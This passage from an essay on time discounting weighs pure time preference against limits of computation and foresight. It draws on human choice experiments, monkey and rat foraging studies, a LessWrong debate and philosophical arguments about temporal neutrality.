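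Chen and colleagues offer several reasons why models might ignore deeper lines. The models may be unable to carry values back through a long text, or may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. They may also lose track of the board, in which case ignoring distant positions would be sensible, as it is for a planner whose model of the world is unreliable. Asking models to write out the board after each imagined move could test this last explanation. If their errors grew quickly with depth, a short horizon would be a good response to their difficulty tracking the board.

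All these results come from one game and from models released in 2025 or earlier. The models with hidden reasoning may search differently.

### Where extra resources go

A planner with more computation doesn't have to look further ahead. With ten times the budget, the six-step planner with ten options per step could search a seventh step, or it could stay at six and make its estimates more accurate. The better use depends on whether its mistakes come from missing later consequences or from misjudging the ones it has already found.

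The laboratory players gained at least as much from overlooking fewer patterns as from looking further ahead. The language models that won most often considered more first moves and gave more weight to their opponents' threats.

Players can also do their computing before the game starts. In Orton's model, a player uses a powerful chess program to prepare moves in advance, plays them from memory, and searches only in positions she hasn't prepared. She may play a move that rests on an hour of analysis without looking ahead when she plays it. Measuring only how far she searches during the game would make her seem far more short-sighted than she is.

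This weakens the test of giving an agent more computation to see whether its short horizon comes from limited search or from discounting. If the agent then looks further ahead, limited computation was at least part of the reason for its short horizon. But an agent that doesn't look further ahead may still care equally about every step and have found a better use for the extra computation.

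## Whether impatience fades when the choice is made easier

A researcher can make a choice easier or harder instead of giving the agent more computation. If people discount because their computation is limited, they should discount less when a choice is easy and make similar errors in hard problems that involve no delay. Neither effect would follow from a pure time preference. Gabaix and Laibson's agent errs only in picturing the future, so it shouldn't make such errors in a problem without delay.

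### Payments that shrink but arrive at once

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) gave 500 people recruited online 18 choices about delayed payments and 18 matching problems without a delay. In a delay problem, a person might compare $50 in 12 months with a list of smaller amounts paid now. The point in the list where she stops preferring the $50 shows what the delayed $50 is worth to her now. In the matching problem, called an atemporal mirror, she values $50 that the experimenters reduce by 4 per cent 12 times in a row and pay immediately. The correct value is 50 × 0.96^12, or $30.64. Impatience can't affect the answer, because nobody has to wait.

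People still answered like hyperbolic discounters. They undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times, even though these mistakes could cost them real money. The delayed payments were hypothetical, which allowed delays of up to seven years. Enke and colleagues measure yearly impatience, the share of a payment's value that a year of delay removes. In the choices about delayed payments, yearly impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the mirrors it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 extra rounds of shrinking, which is 86 per cent as much. The paper's appendix gives 5.8 and 5.1 points, or 89 per cent.

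The likely cause is that people react too little to the number of steps. Someone who switched halfway down every list would value $50 at $25 whatever the delay. Her yearly impatience would then appear to be nearly 100 per cent for a delay of one month, 50 per cent for a year and 9 per cent for seven years. She would look very impatient over short delays and quite patient over long ones, even though she had ignored the delay.

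This example also shows a possible weakness in the method. People who are unsure may tend to pick answers near the middle of any list, which would produce similar answers in both tasks. This would still be an error rather than a preference, but it might have little effect on choices outside such lists. Enke and colleagues note that when experiments ask people to divide a budget between dates, they often find that people give no special weight to immediate rewards.

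People who undervalued a mirror also tended to undervalue the matching delayed payment. The correlation was 0.34, about what other researchers have found between the same people's answers to the same delay questions several months apart. Blurred foresight can't explain errors in the mirrors, so it probably isn't the main reason for the hyperbolic curve in choices about money either. Enke and colleagues attribute the curve to the difficulty of combining an amount and a delay into one value. Their account also applies to Read's finding that several short waits produce more discounting than one long wait, because the same inconsistency appeared just as strongly in the mirrors.

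Other researchers have disputed the mirror method, though their criticism concerns a study of gambles rather than impatience. In that study, Oprea found that people value a 10 per cent chance of $25 much as they value a certain payment of 10 per cent of $25. According to the research blog Data Colada, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed his data and argued that the experiment had confused people, since 75 per cent of them made errors on the comprehension questions. Oprea (2025) replies in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that among the quarter who made no errors, the result disappears at the median but still holds on average.

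Their dispute doesn't involve the data on delay, but if the descriptions in that study also confused people, the results would show that they misread the mirrors rather than that they find discounting hard. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) also report, in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, that different methods for detecting mistakes in risky choices pick out different choices. Two of those methods, asking about confidence and looking for the same pattern in a task with a right answer, resemble the ones Enke and colleagues use, though in the study of delay, at least, the two agreed.

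### Doubts and complicated sums

In another part of the study, 645 people made hypothetical choices and said how sure they were of the value they had put on each later payment. They expressed some doubt about 75 per cent of their decisions. When a problem came up twice, they gave a different answer 60 per cent of the time.

When people had doubts about their decisions, yearly impatience was 4.5 times as high for delays of about a month as for delays of seven years, compared with only twice as high when they had none. For decisions with neither doubts nor inconsistent answers, it declined with delay only a tenth as much as it did for the rest. Enke and colleagues infer that errors cause at least 90 per cent of the decline. They assume that confident and doubtful decisions would otherwise look alike, which the study can't establish, though the link between doubt and a steeper decline also held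 when they compared decisions by the same person. A further 500 people showed the same pattern with real food-delivery vouchers and delays of up to a year.

Enke and colleagues also made the choices harder. For 153 people they wrote the amounts as arithmetic problems, so that $40 became (4×8/2) + (8×9/2) − 12, and for 149 others they did the same to the dates. Everyone in these groups had 25 seconds per list. Average doubt rose from 22 to 35 per cent, and the share of inconsistent answers rose from 60 to 67 per cent. People became more impatient over short delays, and their impatience fell faster as the delay grew. This is good evidence that difficulty bends the discount curve, although it doesn't separate the effect of the arithmetic from that of the time limit. It also doesn't show what would happen if the choice were easier than usual.

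These results are about the hyperbolic shape of discounting, not the level of impatience. People who were unsure looked less patient than confident people over short delays and more patient over long ones, so difficulty can change the shape of the curve without making people more impatient overall. Enke and colleagues don't compare the level of impatience in the two tasks, because they themselves set the rate of shrinking in the mirrors. The abstract of the journal version, *Complexity and Time* (2025), also limits the claim to discount rates over money.

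### Getting people to think harder

Asking people to explain a choice may make them think about it more carefully. Gershman and Bhui reanalysed an experiment by Ballard and colleagues in which 1,382 people each considered one hypothetical immediate reward of between $20 and $2,000. They stated what amount in a month would be equally attractive, and some had to justify their answer in two or three sentences.

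People asked to give written reasons for their answers discounted less, mainly when the reward was small, and their answers varied less. This fits Gershman and Bhui's model, in which people already think hard about large sums and so gain less from a prompt. But the effect could also be weak for large sums because any discounting that remains is a preference. Ballard and colleagues attributed the pattern to self-control. A demand effect is possible too, since someone who has to defend an answer in writing may choose one that sounds prudent. The lower variation doesn't show which explanation is right, because each person gave only one answer, so the spread may reflect differences in people's preferences as well as noise in their thinking.

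Gershman and Bhui then compared their model with six others on 27 hypothetical choices by each of 1,284 Mexican students. Their model had only two adjustable parameters, but the probability that it was the best-fitting model for the most people was above 99 per cent. It did less well in a new experiment, in which 221 people chose between a hypothetical $1 now and a larger sum in one to six months. A hyperbolic model had the strongest support in that experiment, with a probability of 61 per cent. The hyperbolic model lets patience and consistency vary with the size of the reward but doesn't explain why they do.

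The new experiment supported two of Gershman and Bhui's more detailed predictions. The later rewards varied little for half the participants and a lot for the other half. Larger rewards made choices more consistent in both groups, but the effect was weaker when rewards varied a lot. The variation made no difference to how strongly reward size affected patience. Together, the two data sets give good evidence that people make more patient and more consistent choices about larger sums. They give weaker evidence that extra mental effort is the reason, because neither study measured or changed how hard people thought.

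Studies of mental load and waiting have a similar problem, because a distracted or hurried person may calculate less well but may also find it harder to resist temptation. Enke and colleagues cite experiments in which load, time pressure or wording changed how much people discounted, including work by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova on waiting before a choice. Gershman and Bhui cite a study in which disrupting activity in the front of the brain weakened the effect of reward size on patience. They take this as a sign that people can control how precisely they picture the future, but those brain regions are also involved in self-control.

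Imagining the future seems to make people more patient. Gershman and Bhui cite studies in which people discounted later rewards less after they imagined spending them, pictured them in more detail or saw reminders of personal events alongside the offer. But these prompts also draw attention to the later reward and may hint at the answer the researchers want, so future losses would make a better test. Imagining paying a bill due next year should make it seem larger if picturing the future corrects an imprecise estimate, but smaller if the prompts only make the future more appealing.

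Limited computation could also explain some effects of training and discussion. In studies that Enke and colleagues list, a randomised classroom programme made children less impatient, and groups of three chose more patiently than individuals. But a lesson that encourages patience could change what children value, or teach them which answer adults approve of, without improving their calculations.

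### Monkeys that hurry in one task and wait in another

Laboratory animals seem far more impatient than people, but Pearson, Hayden and Platt (2010) point out in *Explicit Information Reduces Discounting Behavior in Monkeys* that the same animals may store food, stalk prey or travel a long way to feed. Their apparent impatience may come from the standard laboratory task, in which an animal repeatedly chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Researchers add a pause after the reward so that both options take equally long and the animal can't start the next trial sooner by taking the small reward. To get the most reward per minute, the animal should then always take the larger one.

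Suppose each trial lasts six seconds, with another second before the next one, and a monkey can have 75 microlitres of drink after one second or 135 after four. The monkey may choose badly if it doesn't take into account the pause between the drink and the next trial.

| How the monkey counts the pause after the reward | Small reward, per second | Large reward, per second |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 10.7 | 19.3 |
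| At half its length | 16.7 | 22.5 |
| Not at all | 37.5 | 27.0 |

A monkey that ignored the pause after each reward would take the small reward even if it were perfectly patient. Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013), in *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting*, tested this explanation by varying the pause. They fitted the choices with a model in which monkeys try to get the most reward per unit of time. According to *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, the fitted pause was shorter than the real one at every length tested, so the monkeys seemed to take the pauses into account, but not enough.

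Monkeys appeared less impatient when researchers made the pause after a reward easier to notice, either by displaying its length or by giving a small extra reward when it ended. This is close to a direct test of whether impatience fades when a choice gets easier. Why the monkeys underweight the pause is less clear. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* argues that animals judge intervals of this length too accurately for misjudged time to be the whole explanation. The monkeys may be less attentive once they have the reward and can't affect what happens next.

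In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task than in a Standard Intertemporal Choice Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) gave four rhesus monkeys both the standard task and a foraging task in the same sessions. In the standard task, delaying a reward by 1.3 to 2.6 seconds halved its value to the monkeys. A monkey that discounted this steeply could prefer 75 microlitres immediately to 212 microlitres after six seconds.

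The foraging task imitated a fruit tree that gradually empties. Staying gave a drink after 0.6 seconds, starting at 333 microlitres and shrinking by about 22 each time. Leaving gave nothing and took 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds, but the next tree was full. If leaving takes eight seconds, each choice adds a one-second pause, and reaction times are negligible, the monkey does best to leave after nine drinks, averaging 94 microlitres a second. The ninth drink yields 98 a second, but the tenth would yield only 84. An impatient monkey would stay longer, because leaving delays the next drink.

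In the foraging task, all four monkeys left much earlier than their choices in the standard task implied. The rule that maximizes reward per second predicted their departures far better, even though it had no adjustable parameters. When Blanchard and Hayden excluded extreme cases, most of which were probably accidental early departures, they found that three monkeys stayed slightly too long and one was close to the best policy. On days when a monkey seemed unusually impatient in the standard task, it was no more likely to overstay in the foraging task. So the standard task doesn't seem to measure a stable preference, although the monkeys may still be slightly impatient in the foraging task.

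Rats seem to be impatient in both foraging and intertemporal choice tasks. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019) found that rats in one experiment took on average 3.4 more rewards from each patch than was optimal. Lengthening the pause after a reward from 3 to 12 seconds made them leave a patch earlier, so they were taking the pause into account. In another experiment, Kane and colleagues moved three seconds of waiting from after the reward to before it, without changing the total time. Rats then took about two fewer rewards per patch, which is easier to explain if they dislike waiting for a reward than if they care only about reward per minute.

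Kane and colleagues fitted both tasks with a discount curve that combines a fast and a slow exponential decline, whereas Blanchard and Hayden used a simple hyperbola. The more flexible curve may explain part of the difference between the studies. Even so, for all eight rats tested in both tasks, curves fitted to choices in the standard task predicted foraging worse than curves fitted to foraging. Kane and colleagues also found that estimates of discounting fell when they modeled rats as considering all future rewards instead of only the next one. Some of the impatience measured in animals may therefore come from assuming that they consider only the next reward.

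### How much impatience remains

People who feel sure of their choices about money still discount the future. Enke and colleagues summarise discounting with a one-off factor β, which applies to any delay from the present, and a factor δ for each month of delay. In the hypothetical choices, β was 0.87 when people had no doubts about their decisions and 0.72 when they did, while δ hardly differed. Even the 0.87 may reflect mistakes, since people's choices in the mirrors gave a β of 0.85 where the correct value is 1.

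The table shows what $100 in a year would be worth with a δ of 0.96, about what Enke and colleagues estimated for real delays.

| Assumed β | Value now of $100 in a year |
|---|---|
| 0.72, as in decisions with doubts | $44 |
| 0.87, as in decisions without doubts | $53 |
| 1, if β reflects only mistakes | $61 |

On these estimates, about 70 per cent of the discount in doubtful decisions would remain even if β reflected only error. This figure is rough because it assumes that mistakes affect only β.

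People's apparent attachment to immediate rewards shrinks much more, but it doesn't disappear. If a person values the present for its own sake, postponing the earlier and the later payment by the same amount should make her more patient. When Enke and colleagues postponed both by four or six months, yearly impatience fell by three to four percentage points. The drop was no larger for people with more doubts, and mirrors of the same choices showed the opposite effect. This attachment to the present is therefore unlikely to be a mistake of the kind found in the mirrors.

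Risk, as well as time preference, could contribute to the remaining discount. Enke and colleagues told participants to assume that hypothetical payments were certain, but participants' past experience of broken promises may still have affected their choices. The voucher experiment reduced this problem by crediting all vouchers to participants' accounts within ten hours, including those they couldn't use for months.

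The opportunity cost of waiting, such as lost interest, could contribute too. With a δ of 0.96, a payment loses 39 per cent of its value in a year. That is far more than ordinary savings would earn, though someone who urgently needs cash might reasonably discount that much. The vouchers were valid for only seven days, so nobody could save an early one for later, which makes them closer to consumption than money is. Enke and colleagues expect people to make similar mistakes when choosing when to consume something, but say that testing this will require new kinds of experiment.

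## Where a model of a limited agent should put the limit

The experiments on delay don't settle whether the discounting that remains when people feel sure of their choices is a preference. A model of such a person can represent her neglect of later rewards as a discount in her utility function, noise in her beliefs, or a limit on the computation she uses to decide. All three models can fit the same set of choices, but they predict different choices if her circumstances change.

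### Four changes that separate the models

Suppose three agents each choose 10 now over 15 in ten periods. The discounter knows what both rewards are worth but halves the value of anything ten periods away. The noisy agent, from Gabaix and Laibson, is patient, but its simulations are so unreliable at that distance that it moves its estimate of the 15 halfway to zero. The short searcher is also patient, but it stops searching before the tenth period and counts everything beyond that point as zero.

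| Change | Discount in the utility function | Noise in the beliefs | Budget in the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power | Same weight on later rewards | More weight on later rewards, if rewards average about zero | The search may reach further |
| Offer of a binding commitment | No interest if exponential; may pay if hyperbolic | Declines | Accepts if it can think better now than later |
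| Chance to buy time to think | Pays nothing if it already knows the rewards | Pays if more thought could change its choice | Pays if it knows its search is incomplete |
| More options at the same delay | Same weight on later rewards | Same weight, unless the options share the simulations | The search covers fewer steps |

With four times the computing power, the discounter still values the 15 at 7.5. The noisy agent can average four simulations, which raises its estimate to 12 on average, so it usually waits. The short searcher will wait if its search now reaches the tenth step. Searching that far takes 1,024 evaluations if there are two options per step, but ten billion if there are ten options.

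An agent should give something up to commit itself only if it expects to choose worse later. A hyperbolic discounter who foresees a change of mind expects this. The noisy agent expects to know more by then, so it has no reason to commit. For the short searcher, the answer depends on how much time it will have to search later. A chess player who has a week to prepare and ten minutes at the board may want to bind herself to the moves she prepared, but if she will have more time at the board than she has now, she should wait and decide there.

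Offering more thinking time is the best way to tell the discounter from the noisy agent. Suppose the noisy agent has the prior variance of 100 used earlier, has run one simulation, and estimates the later reward at 7.5. It would give up to about 0.7 units of reward for a second simulation and up to about 1.7 to learn the true value, because either might show that the later reward is worth more than 10. The discounter would give up nothing for either. The short searcher would give up some reward for more thinking time if it suspected that there was something beyond its last step, but not if it were certain that everything there was worth zero. A model with a budget must therefore also specify what the agent knows about its own limits.

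Adding options at the same delay can affect the noisy agent as well as the short searcher. If the noisy agent splits four simulations among four later rewards, each reward gets one simulation instead of four, and the agent's average estimate of the reward of 15 drops from 12 to 7.5. The budget then partly causes the noise in the agent's beliefs, and a complete model would need both the budget and the noise. It may also need a discount, since Woodford's households have a planning horizon and a separate degree of patience.

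### Keeping limits out of the utility function

Tyler and his correspondent on LessWrong both opposed building instrumental reasons for discounting into the utility function, though they disagreed about almost everything else. Instrumental reasons concern what the agent can expect or achieve, such as a risk of dying or an inability to predict. They differ from fundamental discounting, which is pure time preference.

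Tyler's reason was that an agent should work out things like its discount rate as it goes along, from its present circumstances and abilities. An agent with a fixed discount adapts badly, because if its forecasts improve, it still neglects the years it can now predict. It may also count the same danger twice. An agent that expects a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, and also has a discount factor of 0.95 in its utility function to allow for that chance, gives next year a weight of only 0.90.

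Another reason to put a search limit in the procedure rather than in the goal is that a search always starts from the present, so its cut-off moves forward as time passes. An ordinary goal assigns an outcome the same value whenever someone considers it. A planner that looks ten years ahead will detect next year a disaster that lies just outside its view today. If its goal stopped at a fixed date, the planner would never give any weight to what happened after that date.

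Tyler and his correspondent disagreed about whether any discounting would remain without the instrumental kind. Tyler thought all of his own discounting was instrumental, while his correspondent thought evolution had given people a real preference for the near future. Even if discounting evolved because it helped our ancestors cope with danger or poor foresight, someone born with it may simply care less about later events. Similarly, people's taste for sugar evolved because sugar supplied energy, yet many people want sweet things that have no calories.

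The correspondent wanted an artificial intelligence to learn its discounting from people and to revise it as people's lives grew longer. Tyler wanted it to be as far-sighted as possible, and compared copying people's short-sightedness to making a weather-forecasting computer look less far ahead because people do. The correspondent's plan also has another problem. If people's discounting changes with their life expectancy, at least some of it is probably instrumental, and a machine with a different life expectancy would have no reason to copy that part.

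### Tyler's test

Tyler proposed a way to tell the two kinds of discounting apart when someone switches to a safer way of life. If her discounting falls along with the risk, he would take this as evidence that it was instrumental, and if it stays the same, as evidence that it was part of her basic preferences.

One reply was that the test shows whether she is rational, not whether some of her discounting is fundamental. Suppose her yearly risk of death falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If she has no pure time preference, the weight she gives next year should rise from 0.95 to 0.99. If she also multiplies by 0.97 because she cares less about later years, it should still rise, from 0.92 to 0.96. But if she has no pure time preference and hasn't noticed that she is safer, she will stay at 0.95, and the test will wrongly count her discounting as fundamental.

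Tyler then suggested a better version, in which an observer works out the discounting that ageing, risk and uncertainty justify and treats any departure from it as fundamental. In the example, dividing 0.92 by 0.95 recovers the 0.97. But the observer has to know what the woman believes about her risks and how well she can calculate, because any mistake the observer doesn't account for will look like a preference. Enke and colleagues found such mistakes when people valued shrinking payments that involved no delay.

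### A go player who plays forever

The correspondent also had a reason to discount future rewards that is unrelated to limited computation. A man intends to play the board game Go in a coffee shop forever. He gains 1 for each win and loses 1 for each defeat. If he plays slowly, a game takes an hour and he wins 70 per cent of the time, so he averages 0.4 an hour. If he plays fast, a game takes 20 minutes and he wins 60 per cent of the time, so he averages only 0.2 a game but 0.6 an hour.

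Both totals are infinite, so he can't choose by comparing them. He can compare earnings per hour instead, and fast play earns more. But then a professional offers him lessons. A week of lessons costs 50, keeps him away from the coffee shop for that week, and turns 1 per cent of his defeats into wins from then on.

Suppose he plays fast for 40 hours a week, which earns him 24. The first week of lessons costs him 74 in all and adds 0.96 to every later week, so it pays for itself after 77 weeks. A second week adds slightly less, since he has fewer defeats left to convert, but it and every week of lessons after it also pay for themselves eventually. If he always takes another week of lessons for that reason, he never plays again and loses 50 a week forever.

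With a discount factor below 1, the endless gain has a finite value, and at some point another lesson is no longer worthwhile.

| Yearly discount factor | Best number of weeks of lessons |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 63 |
| 0.95 | 183 |
| 0.99 | 338 |
| 1 | No best number |

Unlimited computing power would not help the player, because he can already work out the results of every plan. The problem comes from adding up endless gains. The correspondent considered discounting to be the standard way to avoid this problem.

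None of the alternatives solves the whole problem. Maximising average reward over the long run settles the choice between fast and slow play. It fails with the lessons because a single payment has no effect on an endless average, so the player would give up a million for one more lesson. Tyler suggested maximising the total over a fixed number of years and then letting that number grow. Over 40 years without discounting, the player should take 239 weeks of lessons. The best number of weeks keeps rising over longer periods, so an endless life still has no best plan. Tyler thought this hardly mattered, since nobody lives that long or sees that far ahead.

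An ordinary risk of death also makes the total finite. If the player has a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, he should take 183 weeks of lessons, as if he had a discount factor of 0.95. This discounting is instrumental, so the example gives a reason for pure time preference only if the player might live forever. Even then, it shows that discounting would be convenient, which is weak evidence of what he cares about.

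The correspondent added a harder case, in which the player's skill is uncertain. About every six months, a small stroke turns 5 per cent of his wins into defeats, and about once a year, an insight turns 10 per cent of his defeats into wins. These numbers do justify discounting, although the correspondent, who hadn't done the mathematics, guessed that they wouldn't. If strokes and insights arrive at random, the player's expected win rate moves towards 50 per cent, and its distance from 50 per cent shrinks by about 18 per cent a year. He earns nothing on average at 50 per cent, so his expected earnings shrink at the same rate, as if he had a yearly discount factor of 0.82. The benefit of a lesson fades too, and comes to about 250 however long he lives.

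This works only because the win rate settles at the level where a game has an expected payoff of zero. If the win rate settled at 70 per cent, a player who now wins 60 per cent should expect to earn more later. Gabaix and Laibson's model requires a similar condition, that the average reward is near zero.

### Whether pure time preference is rational

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, argued against pure time preference in a 2008 blog post, "Against Discount Rates". He rejected the idea that a poor family's clean water matters 5 per cent more in 2008 than a similar family's does in 2009, and compared it to racial discrimination. He did not object to discounting for inflation, lost investment returns or the risk of catastrophe.

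He also calculated that, at a 5 per cent discount rate, saving one person from torture today would be worth letting 168 people be tortured a century later. The same rate would make Giordano Bruno, who was burned at the stake in 1600, count for as much as 1.2 billion people in 2008. Yudkowsky also mentioned people who wanted to build an artificial intelligence that planned only a thousand years ahead. He wrote that such a machine would accept an action that destroyed the galaxy in 1,001 years. One commenter replied that people within the thousand years would not want to live in a galaxy that was about to explode, so a machine that served them would prevent it. This would protect later generations only to the extent that earlier ones cared about them.

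The Bruno example is weaker than the others. Callender confirms that extending an exponential discount function into the past gives earlier times more weight than the present. But nobody can now help Bruno, so a person can use the function for her decisions without accepting what it implies about the past. She could also care less about times further from the present, whether past or future, though this would bring back the inconsistency that makes economists prefer the exponential form.

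Tyler's correspondent thought that the case for a zero discount rate confused two principles. The first is that a life next year and a life in 101 years have the same value today. The second is that a life one year ahead has the same value whether someone considers it now or a century from now. The second is easier to accept, but it allows any constant discount factor. Yudkowsky needs the first to reach a rate of zero, and the correspondent thought that Yudkowsky had only asserted it. Yudkowsky's comparison of discounting with discrimination appeals to people who already think a date is as irrelevant as skin colour.

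Many early economists agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion. Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* describes a rule by the British economist W. S. Jevons for spreading consumption over time. Jevons multiplied three numbers for each period: the benefit of consuming a little more, the probability of getting it, and a fraction for how much less a future pleasure moves us than a present one. He thought that a person of perfect good sense would keep the probability and drop the fraction. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey attributed time preference to a weak imagination. If he was right, people picture the future poorly, and a model should represent that fault in their beliefs.

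Irving Fisher was less critical of impatience, since he thought poverty could make it partly rational. Samuelson denied that his exponential formula had any bearing on welfare or ethics, though it later became the standard of rational choice.

Philosophers who reject pure time preference usually appeal to temporal neutrality, the view that when a benefit comes in a life doesn't matter in itself. Callender distinguishes two versions of this view. The weaker one forbids only that a person's choices depend on when "now" is, and an exponential discounter satisfies it because her preferences don't reverse as rewards get closer. The stricter one also forbids her to care about the length of the delay, which rules out all discounting. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, uses premises suggested by neutrality to derive the condition that makes discounting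 exponential. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, defends the strict version and a discount rate of zero.

Strict neutrality conflicts with how many people feel about past pain. Derek Parfit imagined a patient who wakes in hospital with no memory of the day before. He either had a long, painful operation yesterday or will have a shorter one tomorrow. Many people would rather learn that the long one is over, even though it means more pain in total. A strict neutralist has to call this preference a mistake, or explain why it matters whether pain is past but not how far in the future it is.

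The main argument for discounting your own future is that you will have changed, so that, roughly, there is less of you around to enjoy the more distant future. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, calls this the best justification but argues that the standard version fails. That version gives two reasons to care about a later self: direct psychological links, such as memories and intentions, and an unbroken chain of such links.

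Direct links fade over the years, but the chain can stay unbroken. Suppose half of a woman's concern depends on the chain, and the other half depends on direct links and fades by 10 per cent a year. A benefit t years away then has a weight of ½ + ½ × 0.9^t. She prefers $100 now to $104 in a year, because the $104 is worth only $98.80 to her now. If both are twenty years further away, she prefers the $104. Someone could charge her a small fee today to exchange $100 in twenty years for $104 in twenty-one, then charge her again in twenty years to change back, leaving her with the original $100 minus two fees.

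This doesn't prove that her preferences are irrational. If she foresees the second exchange, she has no reason to pay for the first. Callender also notes that a change of mind is a fault only if nothing has happened in the meantime to justify it. He concludes in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that non-exponential discounting is often rational, and suggests treating distance in time more like distance in space. People have many reasons to prefer a nearby shop, and nobody expects one formula to cover them all. Greene accepts that if discounting is permissible, non-exponential discounting is too, but he denies that discounting is permissible.

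Some decisions don't depend on the answer. The philosopher Toby Ord looks for comparisons between long-term effects that everyone can agree on, whatever their view of discounting. The go player's choice of speed is an example. Fast play earns more on average in every hour, so it is better at any discount rate. The best number of lessons, however, depends heavily on the rate.

### What choices can reveal

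An observer might not be able to tell from an agent's choices whether it has a pure time preference or a limited search depth. Suppose an agent with ten options per step takes a reward of 1 at the first step and misses a reward of 10 at the seventh. It may have unlimited computation and a discount factor of 0.6, which makes the later reward worth 0.47 from the first step. Or it may be patient but limited to a million evaluations, enough to search only the first six steps. Both explanations predict the same choice, so observing it doesn't make either more likely relative to the other.

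A problem with two options per step would distinguish the two agents. A million evaluations now cover 19 steps, so the patient agent should go for the 10, while the discounter should still take the 1. If each agent makes the wrong choice one time in ten, seeing the agent go for the 10 raises the probability that it is patient from 50 to 90 per cent. An observer could estimate an agent's budget and discount factor together by repeating this with many problems.

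That works only if the budget stays the same from problem to problem. An agent that decides how much to think will think less about rewards it cares little about. Tyler's correspondent stressed this direction of causation, in which an agent doesn't bother to predict because it doesn't care. A short thinking time may therefore reflect low concern rather than low ability. One way to distinguish the two is to offer the agent an immediate prize for correctly describing the route to the reward at the seventh step. An agent that could find the route but didn't care about the reward now has a reason to look for the route, while an agent with too small a budget will still fail.

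Other explanations are harder to exclude. A woman who saves money may want what it will buy, or she may want the money itself. If she has learned accurately what savings are worth to her, both motives can produce the same behaviour while conditions stay the same. But if the government announced that the currency would soon be worthless, only someone who wanted the money itself would keep it.

An agent that always picks the best option for one goal makes the same choices, in every possible problem, as an agent that always picks the worst option for the opposite goal. An observer can't tell the two apart from their choices alone, so they have to assume something about how the agent decides before inferring what it wants. Time limits, eye movements and written reasoning can help support that assumption.

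### When a discount will do

A discount is still a convenient summary for someone who only needs to predict behaviour under stable conditions. A phone company whose customers choose among the same four contracts every year could fit one discount factor to their past choices and use it to forecast the next ones. The company doesn't need to know whether customers are impatient, unsure of their future needs or unwilling to read the whole contract. A single discount factor is easy to estimate, keeps infinite sums finite and works with standard methods of calculation. It is also often accurate enough for averages over many people, as in Woodford's economy of households with different planning horizons.

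The forecast may fail if the company offers forty contracts instead of four, or adds a tool that calculates the total cost of each. Customers who were only impatient would weigh later payments as before, but those who had been calculating badly might choose quite differently. The company would then have to estimate a new discount factor, without knowing in advance whether it would be higher or lower.

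A fixed discount also misrepresents an agent that can change what the discount stands for. Suppose a man values every future year of his life equally and has a 5 per cent chance of dying each year. A treatment that halved this risk would raise his expected remaining life from 20 years to 40. In a model that replaces the risk with a fixed discount factor of 0.95, he lives forever but cares less about each later year, so the treatment is worth nothing to him.
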